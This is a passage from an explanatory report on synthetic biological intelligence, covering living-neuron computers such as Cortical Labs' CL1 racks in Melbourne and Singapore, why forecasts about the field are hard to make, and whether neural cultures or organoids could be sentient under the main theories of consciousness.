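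A team at Princeton University put the electrodes inside the network instead. It built a three-dimensional mesh of tiny metal wires and electrodes, coated it with a thin layer of epoxy, and grew tens of thousands of neurons through it. UA.News' *Princeton University scientists create a computer with living neurons* reports that the researchers followed the network for more than six months and that it distinguished electrical signals by their position and by their timing. One limit of this design is that the neurons have to grow around the mesh from the start.

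### Why linked units are not one larger network

The 20 units in a rack contain 20 separate networks, because a neuron in one unit cannot grow a connection to a neuron in another. If each neuron in a culture of 200,000 makes 1,000 connections, the culture has 200 million synapses, and each one can change with use. Two linked units communicate through at most 59 electrodes each, and software controls what passes between them.

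Linking smaller networks can average out their mistakes, but a larger connected network might combine signals in ways that no single smaller one can. Flat cultures could grow wider without running out of oxygen, because every cell stays close to the liquid. But a wider culture needs more electrodes for the same coverage, and nobody has established that adding neurons makes a culture better at a task. The Pong experiment could not settle this, because its larger cultures were also older.

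Comparisons with animals hide these differences. IO+ compares the Singapore rack's estimated 16 million neurons to the number in a frog's brain, but the rack's neurons do not form one connected brain as a frog's do.

Comparing a single culture with an insect is also misleading. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, fewer than a CL1, yet it can fly, find food, court a mate and remember smells. In the grid task, cultures with more neurons than a fly had trouble learning whether to turn left or right.

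A fly's neurons belong to thousands of types, arranged in circuits that evolved for particular jobs, and its sense organs supply thousands of signals at once. A culture has fewer cell types, no circuits that evolved for its task and a few dozen electrodes. A culture with 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has, would have the same limits. How the neurons connect and what signals they receive matter at least as much as how many there are.

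### What is running now?

A CL1 costs about $35,000, or $20,000 per unit in a rack, according to Jacobs. A full rack of 30 would cost $600,000. Remote access cost $300 a week at launch, or about $1,300 a month. In August 2026 The Straits Times reported a price of $2,200 a month, about half what it says major cloud companies charge for a high-end AI chip. The two rental prices may cover different services.

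Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs' push to commercialise biological computing* reports that the company displayed 30 units at a trade show in Spain in March 2025. Jacobs writes that the company began shipping its first 115 commercial systems that year, though they may not all have reached customers. According to Yeni Akit, the company says about 40 customers own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and another 4,000 people are on a waiting list, though they have not necessarily placed orders.

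The company's main site is in Melbourne, where The Straits Times reported 120 working units and about 20 paying customers. The customers include research arms of companies and universities, which experiment with robotics and gaming. When The Spectator visited, staff in the server room wore gowns, masks and gloves, and the cells were kept at 37°C.

FinalSpark's remote service is smaller. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* reports that it has 16 organoids, which matches the four arrays of four that Schottlender and colleagues describe. National Geographic mentions thousands of units at the company's facility, but that figure appears to include those still in incubators.

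The Singapore site now has a working prototype. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the site as under construction, and the data centre company DayOne said it would begin with one rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore. The Straits Times reports that the rack went live on 16 July. The partners showed it to guests on 6 August, and the university's medical school, NUS Medicine (2026), announced it on 17 August.

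| Site | Running by August 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 120 CL1 units with remote customers | No figure reported |
| National University of Singapore | One research rack of 20 units | Tests of performance, staffing and safety |
| Larger deployment in Singapore | Nothing yet | Up to 1,000 units |

The partners use the rack for their own research and development. Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* describes it as a first step towards placing units in one of DayOne's commercial data centres. The expansion to 1,000 units depends on regulatory approval and on tests of safety and energy efficiency, and it would also require a steady supply of cells. Even if every culture lasted the full six months, staff would have to replace about 2,000 a year, or five to six a day.

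## Why is the technology's course hard to forecast?

A forecast about SBI could concern what the systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, or whether any of them will become sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Capability, use and sentience could each develop without the others. Drug companies might buy thousands of units to test compounds on neurons, even if those neurons play games badly. A culture might learn to steer a robot well, but nobody might buy it because a cheap chip does the same job. Tissue might also become sentient without being able to do anything useful.

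Writers often conflate these forecasts. *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the plan for a 1,000-unit site in Singapore and warns of an industry that exploits new forms of consciousness. Its author does not think current systems are candidates for sentience, and a thousand copies of a simple culture are no more complex than one. The warning therefore assumes that commercial pressure will lead companies to build more complex tissue. That may be right, but it is a forecast about the technology, and growth in sales is weak evidence for it.

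### Why is there no trend to extend?

Forecasters usually predict a technology's abilities by measuring the same thing several times and extending the trend. Schottlender and colleagues report that SBI experiments use different measures and that a benchmark for comparing platforms is still an open problem. Cortical Labs, for example, demonstrated Pong in 2022 and Doom, a grid world and symbol recognition in 2026. Hits per rally and the percentage of correct symbols measure different things, so they don't form a single trend.

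The hardware shows no trend either. The CL1 has far fewer electrodes than the 2022 Pong system, and probably fewer neurons, but it made the technology available to far more people.

Even if the number of neurons grew steadily, it would be hard to predict ability from it, because nobody knows how the two are related. For example, the field's main roadmap, *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), by Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues, puts the human brain's storage at 2,500 terabytes and an organoid's size at one three-millionth of a brain. It concludes that an organoid should "theoretically" hold about 800 megabytes. This assumes that memory is proportional to size, regardless of how the neurons are connected. No experiment has shown an organoid storing anything close to that amount.

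Developers of silicon AI have measured how errors fall as they add data and computing power, and they use the resulting curves to predict how larger models will perform. To draw a similar curve for neurons, a laboratory would have to grow cultures of several sizes from one batch, give each the same electrode coverage, and test them at the same age on the same task.

Published results are also a biased sample. Schottlender and colleagues note that researchers rarely report negative or unstable results. If 20 groups tried a task and only the two that succeeded published, a reader would see two successes and no failures. Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues (2023) add in *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* that journals hardly require researchers to document an organoid's basic characteristics, which makes it harder to find out why one experiment worked and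 another did not.

Many of the most impressive claims come from companies that sell the systems. Sergiu Pașca, the Stanford neuroscientist who joined four organoids into a sensory pathway, told The New York Times (2025) that a few start-ups were making big claims about organoid computers. For example, according to *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems*, no company selling a platform has backed its energy claims with a published inventory of everything the system consumes, or with a comparison against a matched machine.

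### Why is adoption a separate question?

People will use SBI for computing only if it beats silicon at some job, and silicon keeps improving. The 2023 roadmap compared the brain with Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.102 billion billion calculations a second on 21 megawatts. Schottlender and colleagues make the same comparison with its successor, El Capitan, which performs 1.742 billion billion on 29.6 megawatts. El Capitan is 58% faster and does about 12% more work per watt. Chips built for AI have improved faster, partly because they use less precise arithmetic. An SBI system that would have been competitive in 2023 might therefore not be competitive by the time it is ready.

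Engineers can also borrow from biology to improve silicon chips. Patel and colleagues, two of whom work for Cortical Labs, concede that neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips already outperform living tissue in scalability and robustness. Hartung thinks biocomputing could help engineers improve such chips, according to Spichak (2026) in *Biocomputing*. If so, successful experiments could reduce demand for living computers, because engineers would apply what they learned from the tissue to chips that don't need nutrients.

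As a research tool, SBI competes with laboratory animals and simpler cell tests, and even a culture that performs poorly can be useful. Spichak reports that scientists already use SBI platforms to test whether experimental drugs affect learning. Research use could grow quickly while use for computing stays near zero, so a forecast of units sold is hard to interpret unless it separates the two.

Funding is also uncertain. The Cypriot newspaper Politis attributes the current excitement to investment in anything connected with AI, better methods for growing brain tissue, and progress in brain-computer interfaces, which has made people more tolerant of mixing biology and machines. Investment in AI could fall for reasons unrelated to this technology. Some organoid researchers also expect a backlash against exaggerated claims, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear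 inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*. This could reduce funding for careful work too.

### What would count as a correct forecast of sentience?

Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that a neural culture would be sentient by 2026. The 2023 roadmap's glossary defines sentience in organoids as "basic responsiveness to sensory input". By that definition the prediction was already true, because cultures respond to electrical pulses. If sentience instead means having experiences that feel good or bad, scientists have no agreed test for whether the prediction came true.

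More data may not settle whether a culture feels anything, because two scientists could agree on every measurement and still disagree if they hold different theories of consciousness. A survey could measure whether most experts consider a system sentient, but predicting its result would mean forecasting opinion, which could change while the tissue stayed the same.

Forecasters may also need to watch medical and developmental research rather than progress in computing. Researchers who study disease want tissue that resembles a brain as closely as possible, whereas a computing company needs only tissue that can perform its tasks. The largest and most brain-like organoids so far came from developmental research. If that kind of complexity matters for sentience, sentience could appear first in a medical laboratory that has no interest in SBI.

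### What happens when several things must go right?

*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* lists long-term maintenance, a wider range of neurons, insulation of nerve fibres and blood vessels among the unsolved problems, and these concern only the tissue. Consider a forecast that by 2040 customers will pay for SBI because it does some computing job better or more cheaply than silicon. One way to break it down is into five conditions:

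- The tissue works for long enough, or staff can replace it without losing what it learned.
- Laboratories can keep enough tissue alive for a difficult task.
- Electrodes can exchange sufficiently detailed signals with it.
- Training produces a lasting skill, and the method works on new batches.
- The whole system beats silicon on cost, speed or energy.

If the conditions are independent, meaning that success in one does not change the chance of another, the probability that all five hold is the product of their separate probabilities. The numbers below only illustrate the arithmetic:

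| Probability of each condition | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 0.3 for every condition | 0.2% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 | 5.0% |
| 0.6 for every condition | 7.8% |
| 0.8 for every condition | 32.8% |

Two people could disagree moderately about each condition, one giving it a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8, and their overall probabilities would differ by a factor of 135. The optimist would also have to accept that the technology will probably fail, despite thinking that each condition will probably be met.

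Real conditions are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a large, well-run research programme gets going. With it, each condition has a probability of 0.9, and without it, 0.3. Averaged over the two cases, each condition still has a probability of 0.6. But the probability of all five is now:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 29.6%

This is nearly four times the 7.8% in the table, because the successes tend to come together.

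Conditions can also work against each other. For example, larger pieces of tissue are harder to reach with electrodes. Suppose large tissue and good electrode contact each have a 0.6 chance overall, but the chance of good contact is only 0.4 if the tissue is large. The chance of having both is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.36 if they were independent. If the other three conditions are independent and each has a 0.6 chance, the chance of meeting all five falls from 7.8% to 5.2%.

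A forecaster who does not know how the five conditions depend on one another can say very little about the probability that all of them will be met. If each has a probability of 0.8, the joint probability is 80% when they all succeed or fail together, but zero when no two ever fail together, because one of them then always fails.

The better method is to estimate each condition assuming the earlier ones have been met. For example, if engineers can train any new culture in minutes, it matters much less that each one dies after six months. The last condition could instead become harder to meet, because silicon has more time to improve while engineers work on the other four.

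The estimate also depends on which conditions are listed. Adding five more at 0.8 each would cut the optimist's 33% to 11%, so a sceptic can make almost any project look very unlikely to succeed by dividing it into enough steps. Some steps may also be unnecessary, since flat cultures don't need blood vessels and a small culture might be enough for some jobs. A fair estimate has to add the chances of succeeding by these other routes.

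### Which past technologies are fair comparisons?

Another approach is to look at how similar technologies turned out. *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical* points to deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers. Deep learning grew from a niche research topic to the dominant method in AI in the 2010s, so unimpressive early demonstrations do not prove that a technology will stay small.

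Several advantages helped deep learning spread. Larger networks trained on more data generally performed better. Researchers could compare methods on public tests, and in 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers could also train networks on graphics chips that manufacturers already mass-produced for video games, and copy a trained network at almost no cost. SBI has no comparable tests, no known benefit from size and no cheap way to copy a trained system. Its closest equivalent to the graphics chip is cell-culture equipment that drug companies already pay for.

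DNA computing is a less encouraging comparison. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA to find a route through seven points, and many people hoped that trillions of molecules working in parallel would outperform electronic computers. But his method needed exponentially more DNA as the number of points rose. DNA never became a general rival to silicon, and the 2023 roadmap notes that "biological computing" came to refer mainly to storing data in DNA. Expecting the same of SBI means assuming it will meet a similar barrier to growth. SBI faces many barriers, but nobody has shown that the amount of tissue it needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

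Neuron-controlled robots are the closest precedent, because they are an early form of SBI. Groups went on building them for two decades, so Politis is too harsh in saying that the first experiments in two-way communication led nowhere, but none of the robots became a practical product. Expecting this record to continue assumes that human stem-cell neurons, standard units and commercial funding make little difference. These clearly make experiments easier to run, but they have not yet made the neurons' skills last.

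Interviewed for *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells* (Hollender, 2023), Hartung likened organoid intelligence to the human genome project when its first genes were being sequenced. But geneticists knew roughly how long the genome was, so they could estimate how much they had left to sequence. Morales Pantoja and colleagues compare organoids to early computers, whose makers used any parts that worked before they standardised vacuum tubes and built reliable logic gates. That comparison assumes that engineers can make living parts equally predictable, which they have not yet done.

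We can't infer a one-in-three chance of success from one success and two disappointments, because people remember deep learning for its success and have forgotten most of the technologies that failed. A technology that looks like a disappointment can also succeed later. Scientists had proposed artificial neurons by 1943, and for more than half a century afterward a forecaster could have classed neural networks among the disappointments.

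### How have earlier predictions turned out?

The 2023 roadmap gives the most detailed set of aims to check:

| Aim in 2023 | Position in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organoids with about 10 million neural cells, up from fewer than 100,000 | One laboratory grew an organoid with 6 to 7 million neurons to study development; FinalSpark's have about 10,000 | Close, but not in SBI |
| Channels or vessels that supply large organoids | Rudimentary vessels exist; most organoids still rely on diffusion | Partly met |
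| Electrodes around the whole organoid | Research groups have built them; commercial systems use simpler arrays | Met in laboratories |
| Genes and receptors needed for memory | Researchers found them in human organoids in 2025 | Largely met |
| Organoids that learn from feedback | Mouse organoids learned to balance a pole but did not retain the skill for long | Partly met |
| Brain organoids connected to sensory ones | A four-part sensory pathway exists, but nobody has given it a task | Partly met |
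| Standard tests of learning | No benchmark works across platforms | Not met |
| Faster decisions and better energy efficiency than silicon | No fair comparison has shown either | Not shown |

Biologists and electrode designers have made the most progress, and the goals closest to useful computing are the furthest from being met. This fits the field's incentives, because better organoids and electrodes are useful in medicine even if they never compute anything. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* calls Brainoware's 2023 speech task a milestone for organoid intelligence, but in that experiment software learned to read the answers from the organoid's activity.

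The roadmap's text sets no deadlines for these aims, so there is no schedule to judge them against. The workshop that preceded it in 2022 gave a timeframe of "the coming decade", which would allow until about 2032. It also proposed a more specific challenge for organoids: recognising all ten handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images. At the time, flat cultures had not solved this task. By 2026 the Dresden group's culture could tell zeros from ones, but it did much worse at distinguishing four digits.

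Hartung also told Hollender that repeating the Pong experiment with organoids would satisfy the basic definition of organoid intelligence, and that Cortical Labs was already testing this. The company's best-known results since then have come from flat cultures rather than organoids. The Santa Cruz team's pole-balancing organoids arguably met an equivalent standard, though not a demanding one.

Predictions about silicon have been less accurate. The roadmap argued that energy use was preventing AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving, and that large companies were beginning to reach the limits of machine learning. Companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, and AI has improved greatly without any living tissue. No result could refute the headline of *Real AI will need biology*, Science in Public's publicity piece for the roadmap and Cortical Labs, because supporters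 can always reply that the latest system is not "real" AI.

Hartung's forecasts about timing were more cautious. In 2023 he said it would take decades to build something comparable to any type of computer, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Efficient and powerful biological computing harnesses brain organoids* (2023). CBS News reported a similar estimate from him for a system with the brain power of a mouse. Nothing so far contradicts either estimate, but three years is too short to confirm them.

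### What do experts expect now?

No published expert survey or forecasting question appears to give a usable probability for any of the three forecasts. There also seems to be no Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. Morales Pantoja and colleagues describe how bioethicists at Johns Hopkins interviewed 60 people about their attitudes toward organoid research, but the interviewers did not ask for predictions.

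Individual experts' opinions mostly lack dates or measures. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers would be "way more useful than quantum computers today". He has an interest in the outcome, and since quantum computers have few practical uses today, his prediction could come true while biocomputers remain a specialist tool. Hartung expects that a biocomputer might need several years of training, which would limit its applications. Tissue that dies after six months could not complete that training.

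Bloomberg Law described the technology in March 2026 as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream computing, a range too wide to plan around. Stanford law professor Hank Greely says that many of the more troubling scenarios for organoids are a long way off and some may never arise (Undark, *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, 2026).

A better question would specify the result, who judges it, and the date. For example, will a laboratory with no financial tie to the manufacturer publish an experiment by the end of 2030 in which neural tissue keeps a learned skill for 30 days, with the encoder and decoder frozen throughout? Forecasters could assign a probability to that, and their forecasts could be scored afterwards.

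### Why does the uncertainty matter for decisions?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

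*Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical* warns that every dollar invested in biological data centres depends on the assumption that the tissue does not matter morally. If companies build more complex tissue, evidence against that assumption would arrive when abandoning it is most expensive.

SBI still seems to be at the early stage, with few customers. At the reported rack price, 1,000 units in Singapore would cost $20 million, or 0.1% of the $20 billion valuation that DayOne, their prospective host, was seeking, according to the post. DayOne could abandon the project without much damage, but Cortical Labs could not, because the units are its business. Suppliers may therefore come to depend on the technology long before the wider economy does.

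The dilemma has exceptions. Governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals after whole industries had come to rely on them, although a great deal of harm had already occurred. People can also foresee some effects early. For example, researchers raised the possibility of conscious organoids before anyone sold a CL1. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For SBI, that would favour small trials and short contracts over large sites that take years to pay for themselves.

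### What should change a forecast?

New evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it distinguishes between success and failure. Suppose someone gives SBI a 5% chance of becoming a useful computer, or odds of 1 to 19. A company then releases an impressive video. If the chance of such a video is 90% when the technology will succeed and 80% when it won't, the odds rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, and the probability rises from 5% to 5.6%. If an independent laboratory instead reports a result that is ten times as likely when the technology will succeed, the odds become 10 to 19 and the probability rises to 34%.

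By that standard, these are some of the more informative signs:

| Forecast | Should raise it | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Outside laboratories repeat a result on new cultures with settings chosen in advance | Each new culture needs its own long search for settings |
| Ability | A skill lasts for weeks while the software stays frozen | Cultures keep having to relearn the task in each session |
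| Ability | Scores rise with culture size when age and electrode coverage are the same | Larger cultures do no better |
| Use in computing | Customers renew contracts for finished computing work | Customers use the units only to study neurons |
| Use in computing | A full count of energy and cost favours SBI over the best silicon system for the same job | Neuromorphic chips do the same job without living cells |
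| Use in research | Changes in a culture's performance predict how drugs affect patients | Simpler cell tests predict this equally well |
| Sentience | Tissue develops features that rival theories of consciousness had agreed on beforehand | Those features remain absent as performance improves |

Forecasters will soon be able to check some of the field's progress. This Life Mag's *How Scientists Are Growing Computers From Human Brain Cells* (2025) reports that a team at the University of California San Diego has proposed using organoid-based systems to predict the spread of oil spills in the Amazon by 2028. The proposal is easier to check than most claims in the field because it has a date and a practical task. The predictions would be evidence of ability only if they were better than those of the same software without the organoids. In Singapore, the partners must decide whether to expand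 beyond their 20-unit rack. If they expand after publishing good results on performance and energy, forecasts of commercial use should rise, but an expansion without published results would mainly show that investors are still willing to pay.

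## Could such a system be sentient?

Kagan and colleagues titled their 2022 Pong paper *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. Most readers take sentience to mean a capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. The team did not test for feelings or claim to have found any, so part of the dispute that followed was about what "sentience" means. Whether neural tissue in a dish could feel anything is a separate question, and it depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

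### What did "exhibit sentience" mean?

Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By this definition, a culture is sentient if it responds to stimulation and usefully adjusts its responses. On the day their paper came out, Kagan said the neurons showed no signs of consciousness, according to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*.

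According to the DishBrain team's 2023 reply, Balci and colleagues considered the use of "sentient" and "intelligent" unsupported, thought the team had oversold its work, and did not want misunderstandings to fuel ethical debates.

In that reply, Kagan and colleagues say they meant the word to be "deflationary", giving a grand term a modest, testable meaning. They took it from work on the free energy principle, where "sentient behavior" means acting to make inputs more predictable. They had added a definition of sentience after other scientists commented on an early draft.

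The two sides therefore partly mean different things by "sentience." Most critics accepted that the cultures adapted to stimulation, which is all the title claims if the word is used in its technical sense. In the ordinary sense, the title claims that the cultures felt something, which the team did not assert.

But the technical sense is so broad that it covers ordinary software. The small program that competed with cultures in the grid-world task also responds to inputs and adjusts its responses, so it would count as sentient. The technical sense is also not fully separate from consciousness, since the first source the reply cites for it is titled *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*.

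The Pong paper uses "sentience" to describe adaptive responses. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) strongly recommends against using the word this way. In bioethics, animal law and the science of animal welfare, a sentient being is one that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids the word because people use it in such different ways. The Pong paper could have reported all its findings using the term "adaptive responses" instead.

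### Can something be conscious without feeling good or bad?

Consciousness is broader than sentience because it includes any experience. A system that experienced a faint flicker without liking or disliking it would be conscious but not sentient.

*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* treats neutral experience as the easiest kind for an organoid to achieve, then pleasure and pain, then more developed thought. This order is plausible but uncertain. Some neuroscientists, including Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, think that basic feelings are the oldest form of consciousness. If they are right, an organoid might not have neutral experiences first.

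People who have lost a limb can feel pain where it used to be, so the brain can produce pain without receptors in the place that seems to hurt. The lack of pain receptors in brain tissue therefore does not by itself rule out pain in an organoid. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* adds that suffering does not have to be pain. An organoid might suffer from a lack of sensory input, for example.

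Learning to avoid a stimulus is, by itself, weak evidence that the stimulus feels unpleasant. DishBrain's cultures learned to miss the ball less often when misses led to random pulses, which might suggest that they disliked the pulses. But Sinapayen and colleagues showed that even three simulated neurons can learn to avoid stimulation using only a rule about the timing of spikes.

### Why might neural tissue be sentient?

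The argument for taking the possibility seriously has three premises:

1. Brains are the only things we know to support experience.
2. Cultures and organoids are made of the same kind of tissue.
3. A closed loop supplies some of what isolated tissue lacks, because the tissue's activity affects what happens to it next.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it supports less than it seems to. Most of a brain's neurons may contribute nothing directly to experience. Birch points out that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons, while the cortex has only 16 billion. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. Even the cortex does not always support experience, since people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep and in some seizures. Experience must therefore depend partly on how neurons connect and what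 they are doing.

The strength of the second premise depends on the tissue. A flat culture has living human neurons but almost none of a brain's organisation. An organoid resembles a brain more closely, and Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argue that the resemblance could extend to consciousness. They compare it to a heart organoid, which starts to beat once it is mature enough, and ask why consciousness should be an exception if brain organoids develop many of the brain's other functions.

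Single heart muscle cells can beat, so a heart organoid needs no special arrangement of cells to beat. But nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the arrangement of a whole brain. Organoids follow an embryo's developmental programme imperfectly. When an organoid develops without chemical guidance, some regions may appear twice and others not at all.

Wood and colleagues make the better point that scientists once doubted human brain tissue could develop outside an embryo, and were proved wrong when it grew in organoids. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that organoids can never become conscious, but it does not show that they will. They also limit their argument to organoids with several brain regions, so it does not apply to the CL1's flat cultures.

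Only the third premise sets SBI apart from other laboratory tissue. Whether a closed loop makes a culture more likely to be conscious depends on why a body might matter for consciousness.

### Does a conscious brain need a body?

*The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) gives the most detailed argument that growing in a body matters for consciousness. Every brain we know to be conscious has grown in a body that senses and acts. Croxford and Bayne propose that only a brain with such a history has a real chance of supporting consciousness.

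Croxford and Bayne think that without signals from a body and its surroundings, neural tissue is very unlikely to develop the organisation that consciousness requires. Their reason is that experience shapes the brain as it grows, strengthening some connections and removing others. For example, people born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten still have lasting trouble seeing shapes, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as a surgeon removes them, even after decades.

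The cataract example shows that a lack of input can damage vision, but the patients are still conscious. Until recently every brain grew in a body, so we cannot tell from known conscious brains whether a body is necessary. Croxford and Bayne accept that their evidence does not prove the rule, but they argue that it puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects the rule.

They also limit their argument to organoids with no inputs or outputs. They set aside organoids connected to sense organs, muscles, robots or computers, which they say raise "fundamentally different" issues, so their paper does not directly cover a culture in a closed loop.

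Such a loop provides little of what they think a brain needs. DishBrain's cultures had formed their networks before they played, and then received a few simple signals in 20-minute sessions. They had no sense of their own position or movement, which the team could not feasibly provide, and no body to regulate. In a CL1, pumps and heaters do the regulating, and the neurons receive no signal when the unit gets too cold. The objection would be weaker for an organoid that controlled a robot and received detailed signals from it throughout the organoid's development.

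**A disconnected hemisphere.** To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect one half of the brain's cortex from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. If that half still had experiences, it would be what Bayne, Seth and Marcello Massimini named an "island of awareness" in 2020. Its experiences would not depend on current input from the senses or body, and it could not express them through movement.

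A conscious disconnected hemisphere would show that a brain can lose contact with its body and remain conscious. It would not show that consciousness can develop without a body, because the hemisphere would have spent years connected to one. Croxford and Bayne accept that a disconnected hemisphere might remain conscious for a time. The same reasoning applies to dreams, which people have while mostly cut off from the world. In 2025, researchers found that disconnected cortex in awake patients produces slow waves like those of deep sleep, which suggests but does not prove that this cortex is unconscious.

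Nobody knows whether or when a human fetus becomes conscious. If it does, a brain needs little experience of the outside world to be conscious. But a fetus can move and sense, and its brain develops together with its other organs, so this case does not show whether a brain could be conscious without a body.

The fetus also matters because organoids resemble developing brains. In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues recorded from cortical organoids for ten months and found bursts of activity that became stronger, more frequent and less regularly spaced, as they do in infants born early. The team then trained a statistical model to estimate an infant's age from its brain waves and applied it to the organoids. For those older than 25 weeks, the model estimated age better than chance.

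Birch calls the result a "wake-up call" but stresses that it does not show the organoids are equivalent to infant brains. The model tested for similarities and did not measure the size of the differences. Croxford and Bayne add that these bursts may prepare a brain for later thought without being a sign of consciousness.

### What about the missing brainstem?

The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and controls sleep, waking and arousal. According to Birch, scientists with very different theories agree that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not conscious. Doctors rely on this when they declare a patient brain-dead and remove organs for donation. Some theorists think the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, produces experience itself. Others think the cortex does, and compare the brainstem to a computer's power cable.

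Current organoids usually have cortical tissue but no working brainstem, and Birch knows of none that sleeps and wakes. Most also lack a thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex and helps parts of the cortex communicate. Stanford's four-part sensory pathway includes tissue that resembles a thalamus, but no brainstem to control arousal.

This seems a stronger argument against sentience than the lack of a body, because evidence from patients supports it. Some children are born with a brainstem but almost no cortex, a condition called hydranencephaly, and Birch thinks we should take seriously the possibility that they are sentient. Most cultures and organoids in SBI have cortical neurons but no brainstem.

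But the human evidence does not apply perfectly to cultured neurons. When a person's brainstem fails, the cortex can no longer maintain coordinated activity. A culture is active without a brainstem, and electronics might one day regulate that activity. Birch therefore proposes that an organoid should count as a "sentience candidate" if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial substitute, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. A sentience candidate is a system whose sentience is uncertain but a realistic enough possibility that ignoring it would be irresponsible. The CL1's software sends pulses to neurons, but it does not regulate arousal or produce sleep-wake cycles.

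Croxford and Bayne doubt that a midbrain in a dish would be enough for sentience. They focus on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory, which gives the midbrain a central role. On their reading, Merker thinks the midbrain matters because it combines information about the body with information about the surroundings. A midbrain that received neither kind of information would not do this.

### Are these systems too small or too simple?

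Birch thinks small size is a poor reason to rule out sentience. A fruit fly has fewer neurons than a CL1. A bee has about a million, roughly as many as some organoids, and Birch considers bees candidates for sentience.

Insects weaken the argument that a culture is too small to be sentient, but they support the argument that it lacks the necessary structure. An insect brain has a region called the central complex, which some scientists think functions like the vertebrate midbrain. A flat culture has no such region. Insects also show complex behaviour that scientists can study, while a culture's only behaviour is what software produces from its spikes.

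Croxford and Bayne also object that a culture's activity may not represent anything. They argue that most theories restrict consciousness to systems that use representations, meaning internal states that stand for something. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it is a word only if someone or something treats it as one. Likewise, a pattern of spikes represents something only if another part of the system uses it as a representation.

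For SBI, the strength of this objection depends on how the system works. In reservoir computing, only the software needs to treat the spikes as information about the task. In a culture that has learned to play Pong, cells near the "motor" electrodes respond to activity that encodes the ball's position, so one part of the tissue arguably uses signals from another. This is at best a very simple representation, and many ordinary computer programs have far richer ones.

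### What do the main theories imply?

Any verdict on an organoid depends on which theory of consciousness one adopts, as *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* points out. Croxford and Bayne cite a review that found 22 theories based on neuroscience alone. These are the main ones:

**Global workspace theory** holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to its many specialised processes, such as those for vision and memory. Bursts of activity spread across a flat culture, but the culture has no specialised processes to receive them. Wood and colleagues think that organoids with several regions may be developing the kind of long-distance signalling the theory requires.

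**Integrated information theory (IIT).** A system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that cannot be reduced to the parts acting separately. The theory calls this amount Φ (phi). Suppose two units can each be on or off, with every combination equally likely. If each unit copies the other's last state, the pair's current state fully determines its next one, which amounts to 2 bits of information. But neither unit's own state tells us anything about what that unit will do next. In a simplified version of the measure:

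Φ = information in the whole - information in the separate parts = 2 - (0 + 0) = 2 bits

If each unit instead keeps its own last state, the result is 2 - (1 + 1) = 0, because the units do not affect each other. Neurons in a culture do affect each other, so according to the full theory, a culture or some part of it would have at least a trace of experience. A kidney organoid might too. Birch regards this version of IIT as too speculative to guide practical decisions. The theory also does not yet explain what makes an experience good or bad.

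According to **higher-order theories**, a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. For example, the brain might check whether a visual signal comes from the world or from its own imagination. Nobody has shown that a culture or an organoid monitors itself like this.

**Recurrent processing theory** holds that we consciously see something when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones and combine features such as colour and shape into an object. Flat cultures and organoids both contain loops of connections, but nobody has shown that these loops combine features into a perception, as the theory requires.

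According to brainstem-centred theories, structures in the midbrain can produce basic experience without a cortex. Under these theories, cortical tissue alone would therefore not be conscious, however much of it a laboratory grew.

**Biological naturalism**, whose leading advocate is Seth, holds that only living things can be conscious. Both kinds of tissue are alive, but being alive is not enough, or every plant would be conscious. Seth also connects experience with the brain's regulation of the body, and an organoid does not regulate a body.

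Few supporters of these theories have applied them to all three kinds of system below, so most of the table is inference:

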